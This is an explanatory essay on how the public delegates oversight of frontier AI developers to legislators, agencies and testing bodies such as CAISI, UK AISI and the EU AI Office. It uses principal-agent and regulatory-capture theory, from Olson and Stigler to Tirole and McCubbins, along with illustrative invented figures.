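# How the public delegates oversight of AI developers to legislators and regulators

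## How the public's oversight of AI developers is delegated

Frontier developers are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their conduct matters to nearly everyone, but hardly anyone outside the companies can observe it. In democracies, people leave this oversight to others. Citizens elect legislators, legislators pass laws and fund agencies, and agencies rely on specialised testing bodies to examine the models. Political scientists call this delegation and analyse it using terms from the economics of contracts.

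### Principals and agents

The principal is the party for whom a task is done, and the agent is the party who does it. When a homeowner hires an electrician to rewire her house, she is the principal and the electrician is the agent. She wants safe wiring but cannot judge whether it is safe, and plaster will hide most of the work. Agency loss is the gap between what she would want if she were fully informed and what the electrician delivers.

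Some of the loss can occur before the work begins, since the homeowner cannot tell a careful electrician from a careless one. The careless one can quote a lower price because he spends less time on each job. Economists call this problem adverse selection: the principal picks the wrong agent because she cannot see the differences that matter. Even a competent electrician may then cut corners inside the walls, where she cannot watch him, which is called moral hazard. She can guard against adverse selection by asking for references or insisting on a licence, but to limit moral hazard she needs a way to inspect the work or to make the electrician pay if it turns out badly.

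The words "if fully informed" matter more in politics than in house repairs. A legislator who votes against a popular AI bill because it would not work causes no agency loss if voters who knew what she knew would have agreed with her. Opinion polls therefore cannot measure agency loss directly, and people who disagree about how dangerous AI is will also disagree about how badly their representatives are serving them.

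### From the voter to the developer

*Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies* (Strøm, 2000) describes parliamentary democracy as a chain of delegation in which each link acts for the one before it. Accountability runs in the opposite direction, with civil servants answering to ministers, ministers to parliament, and members of parliament to voters. A 2003 book with the same title examined four stages of this chain in 17 West European countries: from voters to representatives, from parliament to the prime minister and cabinet, within the cabinet, and from ministers to civil servants.

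Strøm thought the parliamentary chain of delegation was well suited to problems of adverse selection but "a less certain cure for moral hazard", and he counted ineffective accountability and a lack of transparency among its drawbacks. These weaknesses are a problem for AI oversight because much of what the public would want to know happens after officials are chosen, inside companies that are training and testing their models.

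The chain of delegation for frontier AI has a testing body near its end, followed by the developer. The developer works for its shareholders and customers, and the public never hired it. But governments mostly let the developer decide first whether a model is safe to release, and to that extent it also acts for the public. A House of Commons committee heard in 2026 that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them, according to Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

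| Link | What the principal hands over | What the principal can observe | What sanction the principal holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens to legislators | Making law on AI and watching the executive | Votes, speeches and bills; seldom their effects | A vote at the next election, which covers every issue at once |
| Legislators to the executive and its agencies | Applying the law and settling technical detail | Hearings, official reports, audits | Budgets, new statutes, inquiries; in parliamentary systems, removal of the government |
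| Agency to testing body | Examining models and estimating their risks | Test results, including unpublished ones | Appointments, dismissals, funds, reorganisation |
| Testing body to developer | The first judgement of whether a model is safe | The models and documents that the developer supplies | Publicity; fines or bans only where a law provides them, and usually through a separate regulator |

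Voters have only crude control over this chain of delegation. A single vote has to cover taxes, hospitals and schools as well as AI, so voters can discipline a legislator over AI only to the extent that the issue has salience, the weight voters give it when they judge politicians. Studying the matter also takes each citizen more effort than the likely benefit of one vote justifies, which tempts people to leave the work to others (free-riding). Voters have no direct control over the later links in the chain. They cannot dismiss the head of a testing body or demand its results, and can only reward or punish the legislators who might do so.

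### CAISI, UK AISI and the EU AI Office

Three public bodies do most of the work at the far end of the chain in the United States, Britain and the European Union.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under voluntary agreements with developers, it evaluates models for capabilities that may threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI among these developers. The mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* includes no power to compel a developer to do anything. The centre officially took the name in that title after President Trump ordered a replacement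 for the term "artificial intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. The rest of this section uses the older abbreviation, CAISI, for both names because it is better known.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the British government founded in November 2023, tests frontier models before their release and studies how to make them safer. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. *Guardrails for growth* (House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) lists this lack of legal power among ten gaps in British safeguards. By then, the government had tabled a clause that would let it inspect AI companies and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign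 AI firms* (Smith, 2026).

The EU AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. It is the only one of the three backed by powers of compulsion, since the Act allows the Commission to demand documents, evaluate models and fine the companies that provide them.

### The overseer is an agent too

Delegating oversight of AI developers adds a second principal-agent problem to the first, because the public must find a way to control the people who watch developers on its behalf as well as the developers themselves. The homeowner who can't judge her electrician would face the same difficulty if she hired an inspector. The inspector might be lazy, hope for future work from the electrician, or see only the rooms that the electrician unlocks.

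Legislators want to keep their seats, and delegation can help them do so at voters' expense. Fox and Jordan's *Delegation and accountability* models a politician who can either set policy directly or leave the decision to an expert bureaucrat, and who weighs how each choice will affect policy and the next election. Under certain conditions, delegating gives the politician some plausible deniability. A legislator who has delegated AI safety to a technical agency can blame the agency when something goes wrong, and voters may be unable to tell whether the agency was at fault or the legislator gave it too little power.

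Agencies also drift from what legislators meant them to do, more easily when the legislators never wrote it down. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to put CAISI into law. At that point no statute established the centre, so the executive could redirect it without asking Congress. According to NIST, the centre's mandate is to be "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing, to look for dangerous capabilities, and to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. Those tasks can conflict, and a citizen who cares mainly about dangerous capabilities cannot find out which task the centre put first on a given day.

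Even a well-intentioned overseer can miss its own mistakes. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, asks developers to voluntarily give the government early access to models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside party with the relevant expertise can catch a mistake. This objection is harder to dismiss because it does not depend on suspicion of the NSA's motives. The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, which take no money from the developers, also assess the models, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. This would add another agent to the chain, along with more time and expense.

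A chain of fairly reliable agents can serve the public rather poorly because losses at successive links can compound. If, hypothetically, each of four handovers preserved nine tenths of what the principal wanted, about two thirds would reach the end (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). In practice, errors may partly cancel.

### One agent, several principals

The agents described so far each have one principal, but American agencies have several, because voters elect the president and Congress separately and both have authority over the agencies. Economists call this common agency. Bernheim and Whinston (1986), in *Common Agency*, developed a general model of it, in which one agent's action affects several principals who usually want different things. Sometimes the principals choose to share the agent, as manufacturers do when they sell through the same broker. In other cases they share it without having chosen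 to, as when a state and the federal government both tax and regulate a firm.

In the model there are *J* principals. The agent's action, which they cannot see, fixes the probabilities π of the possible outcomes. Each principal places a value on every outcome and promises the agent a payment that depends on which outcome occurs. Write *q* for the principals' valuations added together and *y* for their payments added together. Principals who acted as one would choose the action and the payments that maximise the expected value of what is left over:

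π · (*q* − *y*)

Principals who act separately end up with an action and a total payment *y*₀ that maximise a different expression, subject to the same limits on what the agent can be induced to do:

π · (*q* + (*J* − 1)*y*₀ − *Jy*)

The benefit *q* counts once in both expressions, but each further unit of payment counts *J* times in the second, so stronger incentives look more expensive as the number of principals grows. This is because a principal who improves the agent's incentives pays for the whole improvement, while the others get part of the benefit.

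Bernheim and Whinston proved that principals who don't coordinate still get the agent's chosen action at the lowest total cost, but it may be the wrong action. Lack of coordination generally adds to the principals' losses exactly when hidden information would have caused losses even under full cooperation. Common agency therefore worsens existing moral hazard, and the overseers of AI developers work in conditions where moral hazard is considerable.

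Their model leaves out agents who play principals off against one another, as well as bribes and campaign contributions, though both matter for oversight. An agency that answers to two principals can cite the wishes of one as a reason for disappointing the other, and it has cause to favour whichever can do most for its budget or staff. In a companion article of the same year, Bernheim and Whinston (1986) treated such influence as an auction, in which the policymaker in effect sells a decision to those who want to sway it. One of their examples is a regulator who leaves government for a lucrative job in the industry. In an auction, a few well-organised bidders have an advantage over a large public whose members each have little at stake.

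CAISI is an example of common agency. In October 2026 CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the Commerce Secretary had invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre six months earlier, and that three of its senior staff would now report to them. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The following month ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press account in which two former officials called the White House arrangement informal. The centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking why since August. Some critics feared that officials might alter or play down the centre's findings to suit the industry, while others thought that closeness to the president could bring it prominence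 and money. The evidence comes largely from unnamed officials and does not settle which view is right. It does show that Congress, one of the centre's principals, was learning less about its work while the White House, another principal, was supervising it more closely.

### Three views and five questions

People disagree about whether this arrangement can work, and most hold one of three views. Pessimists expect regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the industry because a few companies with a great deal at stake have more influence than a public whose members each have little at stake. Others think agency loss depends on the design of institutions, and that reporting duties, secure funding and competing overseers can keep it tolerable. A third group thinks governments know too little and move too slowly to command developers, so cooperation through voluntary agreements and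 private auditors will achieve more.

Pessimists, defenders of voluntary cooperation, and those who trust in well-designed oversight disagree on five questions of fact. The first is whether a large and loosely organised public can influence legislators at all, which the pessimists doubt. The second is whether the industry has already captured AI policy, and the pessimists are the most likely to say it has. The third is whether regulators can hire and keep people who understand the systems when the companies they regulate pay so much more. The fourth is what government testers learn when developers decide what to show them, and the case for voluntary cooperation depends most on the answer. The fifth is whether legal powers to compel access would make oversight reliable, which matters most to the case for better design.

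## The case that industry will outweigh the public and capture its regulators

Economists developed the pessimistic view of delegation mostly between the 1950s and the 1990s. It assumes that people put money and effort into politics when they expect to get more back, and a few large companies can expect this far more often than a hundred million citizens can. The view does not depend on politicians being corrupt or officials being lazy.

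### Why the larger total can lose

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the American economist Mancur Olson argued that free-riding can keep people who share an interest from acting together to pursue it. He argued that the problem gets worse as the group grows, because each member's share of the benefit shrinks and organising everyone gets harder.

As an illustration with invented figures, suppose a law to improve oversight of frontier AI developers would be worth $50 to each of 100 million people and would cost each of five developers $500 million. The public would gain $5 billion and the developers would lose $2.5 billion, so a legislature that decided by adding up gains and losses would pass the law. Suppose also that every $10 million either side spends on campaigning shifts the law's chance of passing by ten percentage points in that side's favor.

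| | One citizen | One developer |
|---|---|---|
| Stake in the law | $50 | $500 million |
| Contribution to a campaign | $10 | $10 million |
| Shift in the law's chance of passing | 0.00001 percentage points | 10 percentage points |
| Expected return on the contribution | $0.000005 | $50 million |

The developer gets back five dollars for every dollar it spends, even if the other four developers contribute nothing, while the citizen gets back a tiny fraction of a cent. The public as a whole would get a better return than the developer, since a $10 million campaign for the law would be worth $500 million to its 100 million beneficiaries, but none of them has a selfish reason to pay for it.

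Developers are tempted to free-ride on one another too, but five companies can easily agree to split a cost and will notice if one of them doesn't pay. Raising the same sum from the public means asking millions of people, which itself costs money. Olson thought large groups mostly overcome this problem by offering members something that outsiders cannot have, as a professional association does with insurance or a journal.

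In the same example, the public could even the contest by raising $10 million, which would take $10 from one citizen in a hundred. People do give to causes without working out their return. The sociologists Gerald Marwell and Pamela Oliver argued that a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds contributing worthwhile, and that a few early contributors can sometimes draw in many more. Olson's argument therefore supports the claim that the public will organise much less than its stake would justify, but not that it can't organise at all. Companies can also spend heavily on elections, though how much they gain from it is an empirical question.

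### Why voters do not find out

Citizens who give no money still have votes, but they need to know how to use them. Anthony Downs explained in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) why few of them make the effort to learn, and economists now call the result rational ignorance. If a voter has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding an election, and the right result would certainly bring her the $50, her vote is worth five thousandths of a cent to her. That is too little to justify spending an evening reading an AI bill, whereas a developer's lawyer reads every clause as part of her job.

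Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, describe how this ignorance keeps voters from rewarding politicians who act in their interest and from punishing those who act against it. A legislator who narrows the definition of a "frontier model" in a late amendment may please several companies without losing votes, because few voters will hear of the change or understand it.

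### Regulation as something industries buy

Olson and Downs help to explain how an industry can fight off rules it dislikes. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries often want regulation. He treated it as a product that politicians supply and companies buy, and claimed that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit.

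Stigler named four ways in which an industry might want to use the state's power to coerce. The most obvious is to obtain a cash subsidy, paid for by taxes. An industry can also ask the state to keep out new competitors, fix prices, or interfere with related products, as when butter producers try to suppress margarine. Stigler expected industries to prefer barriers to entry over cash, because newcomers would arrive to share a subsidy. He explained American oil import quotas this way. By his figures, they cost consumers $5 billion a year, when $2.5 billion in cash would have suited the refiners equally well. He also pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the airline business, had not allowed any new trunk line since its creation in 1938.

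The equivalent for a frontier developer would be a licence or testing requirement that is easily affordable for a company with billions in revenue but too expensive for a start-up. Capture can therefore produce strict rules as well as weak ones, and industry leaders' support for a law does not rule out capture.

An industry that wants regulation offers political parties the votes and resources they need. It can raise funds, employ party workers and run campaigns to persuade the public. Stigler thought a legislator who refused favours to ten large industries would face ten well-funded efforts to replace him. The people he had protected would not save him, because policies like oil quotas, farm subsidies and unneeded navy shipyards leave a voter only slightly worse off and seldom decide how he votes.

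Stigler's evidence was weaker than his reputation suggests. In the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks, and he found looser limits where farms had many trucks and where railways carried goods over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. A rule in Texas and Louisiana is stronger evidence of the railways' influence. It allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station but only 7,000 if it served two or more, a difference that wear on the roads can hardly explain. The pattern across all the states is more ambiguous, and Carrigan and Coglianese cite the alternative explanation that railway hauls may be longer in thinly populated states, where heavy trucks endanger fewer people. Stigler also tested whether larger and more urban occupations had obtained licensing laws sooner, but he conceded that these results were "not robust".

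### Why capture is usually partial

In 1976 the economist Sam Peltzman expressed Stigler's theory mathematically and added consumers to it. Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences* explains that the politicians in his model try to maximise their total political support, so they weigh what an industry offers against the support they would lose among voters. If regulation simply went to the highest bidder, politicians would rarely refuse an industry anything.

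Suppose a legislator is deciding how many of ten safety duties to strike from an AI bill. The first deletion gains her 10 units of support from the industry, the second 9, and so on, because companies ask first for what they want most. The first deletion loses her 1 unit of support among voters, the second 2, and so on, as more people notice. She will strike five duties, since the fifth gains her 6 units and loses her 5, while a sixth would gain her 5 and lose her 6. If an accident made voters twice as angry about every deletion, she would strike only three.

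In this invented case, public anger makes a difference, so capture is a matter of degree and depends on how much attention the public pays to the issue. But the industry gets something even when the public is angry, because the politician risks little by making the first concessions. The resulting law contains real duties, and a voter who sees that it passed may conclude that the public won.

Peltzman also warned against treating either side as a single bloc. "In my general model, every identifiable group contains winners and losers," he wrote, as quoted by Chicago Booth. A leading developer might spend $20 million on required testing and still benefit if the requirement drives a smaller rival out of the market.

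### The official who finds something

Stigler hardly distinguished the politicians who write a law from the officials who apply it, which Carrigan and Coglianese count among the main criticisms of his work. The distinction matters in AI oversight because officials at a testing body may see evidence that no legislator sees. The economist Jean Tirole modelled this kind of relationship as a hierarchy of principal, supervisor and agent. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a 1985 working paper published in 1986, he argued that coalitions within an organisation can greatly reduce supervisors' effort and the information they pass upward. Laffont and Tirole (1991) applied this approach to regulators and interest groups in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*.

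In a simplified version with a legislature, an official and a developer, the reasoning goes as follows.

1. The developer knows something that the legislature does not, such as how much its new model would help someone to attack a power grid.
2. The legislature employs an official to investigate. Sometimes she finds proof and sometimes she finds nothing. She can hide proof but cannot forge it, so when she reports that she found nothing, the legislature cannot tell whether this is true.
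3. If she reports the proof, the developer will lose an amount *D* through delayed sales or extra safeguards. It would therefore spend up to *D* to keep her quiet.
4. Favours lose value on the way to her. A cash bribe is a crime, so the developer has to use clumsier means, such as the prospect of a job. Each dollar it spends is worth only *k* dollars to her, where *k* is less than one.
5. The most that the developer can offer is therefore worth *kD* to the official. If the legislature gives her a reward *R* for reporting, silence does not pay as long as *R* ≥ *kD*.

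Suppose the finding would cost the developer $100 million and *k* is 0.02, so the official receives only 2 cents of value for every dollar the developer spends. The developer can still offer her something worth $2 million (0.02 × $100 million). The legislature must make honest reporting worth at least that much to her, but civil services do not usually pay bonuses of this size.

The reward can be something other than money. Carrigan and Coglianese note that some scholars think officials care about their agency's mission as well as their own gain, and an official who would pay $2 million to keep a clear conscience needs no bonus. An official may also expect, without any explicit agreement, that the developer will remember her help when she applies for a job there.

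### Three ways to make silence unprofitable

Rewarding officials with money, promotion or public credit for reporting damaging findings raises *R*. This works best when others can verify the evidence, because an official who gains from bad news has a reason to exaggerate it. *A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort) studies a supervisor whose information is "soft", meaning that she cannot prove it to anyone else. If she did not mind risk, the principal could tie her pay entirely to the whole organisation's performance. Most people do mind risk, so the principal has to protect her against bad luck, which weakens her incentive to tell the truth. Much of what AI testers learn is soft in this sense, because two competent people can read the same results and disagree about whether a model is dangerous.

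Governments can lower *k* by making favours harder to pass, for example by banning gifts, publishing records of meetings, and requiring officials to wait before joining a company they have supervised. Halving *k* in the example would cut the necessary reward to $1 million. But a legislature cannot set *k* directly, as it does a tax rate, because in the model of Faure-Grimaud and colleagues the cost of passing favours depends on how much is at stake and how accurate the supervision is. Waiting periods may also deter the specialists a testing body most needs to hire.

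The legislature can also make one official's silence worth less to the developer by giving the same evidence to several officials. Suppose each official would receive $1 million for reporting, and only two cents of each dollar the developer spends on an official reach her. The developer must then spend $50 million per official to match the reward. If the finding would cost it $100 million, it gains by silencing one official and breaks even with two, but silencing three would cost $150 million, more than the finding itself. The protection is weaker if a single favour can reward all of them, as a developer's reputation for hiring friendly officials might.

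Laffont and Tirole showed that the best response to the threat of capture is to lower the stakes, which in their model means giving regulated firms weaker financial incentives. A firm that keeps all the money it saves can make a large profit from hiding how low its costs are. A firm whose actual costs the government reimburses gains less from hiding them, but it also has less reason to save. In *The politics of government decision making: regulatory institutions*, Laffont and Tirole (2009) also say that limiting what regulators may do or regulate affects how far they come to identify with interest groups.

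This remedy has a drawback for AI oversight. A developer has much more to gain from capturing an official whose report can stop a release than one whose report can only lead to another round of tests. Weak powers therefore make an official less worth capturing, but they also make her findings less useful to the public.

Laffont and Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* also concludes that interest groups have more power when they want inefficient regulation, with inefficiency measured by the gap between what the industry knows and what Congress knows. A developer that wants to keep information from Congress can try to buy an official's silence, while campaigners who want Congress to know more have nothing comparable to buy.

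An official may also agree not to look for problems in the first place. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, added this possibility to Tirole's model, in which the supervisor could only hide what she had found. They concluded that the principal can ignore this kind of collusion if supervision is likely to produce information with little effort. AI oversight may not meet that condition, because tests for dangerous capabilities need scarce specialists and often the developer's help. If an official decides not to run a difficult test, there is no suppressed report for anyone to discover.

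### Two opposite conclusions

Free-market liberals and critics of corporate power both use this body of theory but draw different conclusions from it. The liberals argue that legislators should delegate less power, because any power they create will attract the companies that can profit from it.

The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, makes this argument about AI using the economist Bruce Yandle's idea of "bootleggers and Baptists". The name comes from laws banning Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers quietly welcomed because closed shops sent drinkers their way. In R Street's version, the Baptists are campaigners for AI safety and the bootleggers are established developers. The campaigners may be sincere, but they publicly justify rules whose costs fall most heavily on small companies.

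In R Street's view, AI companies face so much competition that they might well welcome a law that slows their rivals down. It reports that leadership in AI has passed among five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and that quality-adjusted prices have fallen by roughly 80 percent since 2023. R Street would rather rely on "private ordering", in which insurers, standards bodies and rating firms compete to set rules that customers trust.

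In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. He argues that courts can already deal with most of what AI companies might do wrong by applying the general law on fraud, contracts and injury. He also argues that the largest technology companies could shape a statute written specifically for AI in their own favour, whereas general rules apply to everyone. He accepts that new technology may sometimes call for legal change but thinks such change should be rare and modest.

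The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry's power, also fears capture and wants a stronger regulator. It draws many of its lessons from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can keep a drug off the American market. AI Now cites a 2022 estimate that company fees fund 65 percent of the FDA's work. The agency negotiates with the industry over how to use this money and reports to companies on whether it has met its deadlines. AI Now also notes that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, joined the board of the drug company Pfizer within four months of announcing his resignation.

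AI Now also identifies a risk specific to AI. Auditors will probably need cloud computing to test models, and the main American suppliers are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, whose own products need oversight. AI Now wants regulators to assume that companies will try to influence them, and to design their procedures so that companies never set the agenda, but it does not propose excluding industry from all discussion.

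The collusion model helps show where R Street and AI Now disagree. R Street would shrink *D*, since an official with little power over developers has little to sell. AI Now is drawn to an FDA-style power to keep products off the market, which would make *D* very large, so its plan depends on cutting the ties of money and employment that determine *k*. The choice between them depends largely on how much harm developers would do without a regulator, which the theory of capture does not address. In the invented example, the five developers want no law, which would cost the public $5 billion.

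R Street's argument has two further weaknesses. R Street shows that capture "may be a rational strategy" for established developers, but not that they follow it, which only studies of actual AI policy can settle. It also gives little weight to the possibility that a rule can help both large companies and the public. Carrigan and Coglianese raise this point against Stigler, who assumed that the two interests conflict. A testing requirement might burden start-ups and still be worth having if it prevented a serious accident. Private overseers can also collude with developers, and because a developer can legally pay its own auditor, far more of each dollar reaches the auditor than would reach a regulator.

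AI Now's position has its own problem. If companies are as good at shaping rules as AI Now believes, they will try to shape the law that creates the strong regulator, including the provisions meant to keep them at a distance from it.

### A theory that predicts too much

Many costly laws for the benefit of a scattered public have passed, although Olson's and Stigler's arguments suggest that such laws hardly ever should. In the 1970s Congress greatly expanded environmental, health and safety regulation, much of it under Richard Nixon, a conservative president. In 1990 it tightened the limits on acid rain, car exhausts and toxic air pollution. The people who gained from cleaner air were a very large and loosely organised group, and Carrigan and Coglianese point out that industry opposed the new forms of regulation that followed the environmental, consumer and civil rights movements.

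Deregulation was an equally serious problem for the theory. Within about a decade of Stigler's article, the United States had deregulated airlines and trucking, two of his main examples of industries that used the state to keep competitors out.

Stigler's defenders can reply that he himself said some regulations, such as special taxes on whiskey, hurt the industries they cover, and that large industries do not always get what they want. Peltzman (1989), in *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation*, reassessed the theory in light of these changes, and his own model already allowed for politicians who give more weight to voters than to companies. On this account, a clean-air law passes when voters care enough to outweigh the industry.

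But this defence makes the theory harder to test. If the only sign that voters cared enough is that the law passed, the theory fits any outcome and so can't predict which laws will pass. To be useful, it needs either a measure of public feeling taken before the vote or an account of how a scattered public comes to care. The political scientist James Q. Wilson offered such an account, crediting these laws to political entrepreneurs who speak for people too scattered to organise themselves. An essay in ProMarket (2021) for the fiftieth anniversary of Stigler's article praised Stigler above all for asking the right questions, and his work does hold up better as a set of questions than as a general law.

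Pessimists can still argue that industry can influence AI oversight more easily than it could influence air pollution rules. People could see smog and feel it in their lungs, while much of what matters about a frontier model comes to light in private tests. A legislature may pass a popular testing law while the public is paying attention, then leave officials and developers to decide which results count as dangerous. Few voters follow those decisions, and an official's silence may be worth $100 million to a developer.

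## The case that delegation can be designed to serve the public

In the 1980s, a group of American political scientists accepted that voters pay little attention to agencies and asked whether legislators could arrange for someone else to watch the agencies. They thought agency loss depends largely on who can find out what an agency is doing and how early they can object.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

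Congress had a reputation for neglecting its agencies because its committees inspected so little of their work. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, replied that the critics had noticed only "police patrol" oversight, in which legislators and their staff look for trouble themselves by reading documents, commissioning studies, visiting sites and holding hearings. Legislators can also use "fire alarm" oversight. They give citizens and interest groups access to an agency's information and the right to challenge its decisions in court, then wait for someone to complain.

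Alarms take less of legislators' time than patrols because a patrol mostly checks decisions where nothing is wrong. If an agency makes 1,000 decisions a year and each takes ten hours to check, a full patrol would take 10,000 hours. If 20 of those decisions are bad and 40 people complain, half of them without good cause, legislators can look into every complaint in 400 hours, because the people who complain do the work of noticing possible problems.

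Alarms also suit politicians who want to be re-elected. Magazinnik explains in *Introduction to the American Political Process* that alarms let legislators concentrate on what their constituents care about and claim credit for dealing with it. McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that Congress may control its agencies even if it seldom inspects them.

Hall and Miler (2008) point out that procedures reduce the need for individual legislators to step in but do not remove it. Feinstein argues in *Congress in the Administrative State* that congressional oversight significantly affects agencies, even though Congress is poorly designed to provide it.

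Legislators must also decide whom to believe. The German sociologist Max Weber thought that officials escape control by keeping what they know secret. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, argued that whether officials escape control depends on whether legislators can learn from anyone. A legislator can inspect an agency herself, ask its officials, or listen to informed outsiders. Inspection is expensive, and officials and outsiders may both mislead her, so she needs to know who has a motive to lie. If a developer accuses a rival of skipping safety tests, she has more reason to believe it if the accuser would face serious consequences for a false accusation. A legislator who can't learn enough to tell good decisions from bad ones effectively gives up the power she delegates.

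### Procedures that give early warning

Legislators who hear about a bad decision may still be unable to reverse it. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast used a bargaining model to show why in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989), a sequel to their 1987 article on administrative procedures.

In a simplified version, AI testing rules range from 0 (none) to 10 (very strict). The House prefers 4, the Senate 6 and the president 8, and they agree on a law at 6. The agency then enforces the law so loosely that its real strictness is 4.5. The Senate and the president want to return to 6, but the House prefers 4.5 and can block a new law. The agency can settle anywhere between 4 and 8 without new legislation correcting it. If it went as low as 3, all three would want stricter rules, but the House would accept nothing above 5, so they still couldn't restore the original bargain, even though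 their preferences hadn't changed.

McCubbins and colleagues therefore thought legislators should constrain agencies before they act. American agencies usually make rules through notice and comment, in which they publish a proposal and let the public respond before adopting it. Open Casebook's *Rulemaking (APA Section 553)* contrasts this with formal rulemaking, which is rare and involves trial-like hearings. One set of hearings took almost four months and produced a 7,736-page transcript. People who deal with agencies often complain about such delays, but they are partly intended to give affected groups time to alert legislators while the old policy is still in force and before the new one has acquired supporters.

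Procedures also affect whose information influences an agency's decisions. McCubbins and colleagues noted that a drug company had to prove its product was safe before selling it, whereas a chemical stayed on the market unless someone proved it dangerous. Scientific uncertainty therefore hurt drug companies and helped chemical companies. An agency also depends less on well-organised industries if it has money to do its own research and to pay for poorly organised groups to take part in its decisions. McCubbins and colleagues described such choices as stacking the deck in favour of the groups that legislators want to help.

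Legislators may want to help the industry, in which case the same techniques will work against the public. Agencies can also use procedures for their own ends. Magazinnik cites the political scientist Rachel Potter, who emphasises that agencies have the advantage of moving first. President Obama's health care law ran to more than 2,400 pages but did not settle whether women would have to pay for contraception, so the health department settled it by making a rule.

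Notice and comment currently gives the public little protection in American AI testing. It applies when an agency makes rules, and CAISI's voluntary agreements with developers are not rules. Outsiders also cannot comment on a classified threshold such as the one in Executive Order 14409.

### When the public wins a law

Alarms and procedures are of little use until a legislature has passed a law worth enforcing. James Q. Wilson explained when such a law is likely to pass by asking whether its costs and benefits are each concentrated on a few people or spread among many. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong 1982), a review of Wilson's book *The Politics of Regulation*, lists the four kinds of politics that result. The AI examples in the table are illustrations.

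| Kind of politics | Who pays | Who benefits | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Many people, a little each | A few, a great deal each | Public subsidies for data centres |
| Interest-group | A few | A few others | Copyright rules that set publishers against developers |
| Majoritarian | Many | Many | Tax-funded defences against AI-assisted cyberattacks |
| Entrepreneurial | A few | Many | Safety tests that frontier developers must pay for |

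Stigler's theory of regulation best fits what Wilson called client politics, where a small group benefits and the cost is spread across the public. Safety rules for frontier AI look more like what he called entrepreneurial politics, since a handful of developers would bear the cost of protecting everyone else. Wilson argued that passing such a law takes a political entrepreneur who can rally public support, and usually a scandal too.

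The legal scholar Peter Schuck objected to Wilson's scheme because people often don't know in advance who will gain and who will lose. This is a serious difficulty with AI. Testing rules belong to client politics if they mainly protect established developers from competition, as R Street fears, but are closer to majoritarian politics if developers can pass the cost on to hundreds of millions of users. Wilson himself thought no single theory could explain all regulation.

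*Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics* draws on Wilson's work to explain how environmental groups defied Olson's logic. Their model was the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, who labelled votes in Congress as for or against the consumer instead of trying to organise consumers. Reporters spread the labels, and candidates used them against sitting members. Once Nader had roused the public a few times, the threat of doing so again was often enough. Environmental groups copied him by publishing a "Dirty Dozen" list of the legislators with the worst records.

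Rivalry between politicians helped too. In 1970 President Nixon proposed binding national standards for air quality, hoping to outdo Senator Edmund Muskie, the leading contender to run against him. Muskie responded with a tougher bill that required a 90 percent cut in emissions from new cars.

Scandals can break a legislative deadlock when argument has failed to. Congress considered several bills on the purity of food and drugs from the 1890s onwards but passed none until 1906, after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* and magazine exposés had alarmed the public. *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (Culpepper, Lee and Shandler, 2026) tested how scandal affects public opinion about regulating technology companies. Survey participants in France, Germany, Britain and the United States read news coverage of the 2018 scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that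 misused Facebook users' data. In all four countries the coverage increased support for regulation and made the issue more important to people, partly by making them angry.

The experiment measured opinions, which do not always become laws. The Niskanen Center's *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy* describes scandals' record of producing policy change as mixed, especially in the United States. Waiting for a scandal is also a poor plan if the scandal might be the disaster that a law should have prevented.

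Trumbull (2012) is more optimistic than Wilson. *Strength in Numbers* uses cases from several countries to argue that Olson's followers have misread history and that diffuse interests quite often win. On Trumbull's account, the main problem for diffuse interests is convincing legislators that their aims are legitimate, rather than organising, and they do this by forming unlikely alliances with activists, officials and sometimes companies. A widely shared interest has an advantage here, because a developer that asks for weaker testing has to explain how this would benefit anyone else.

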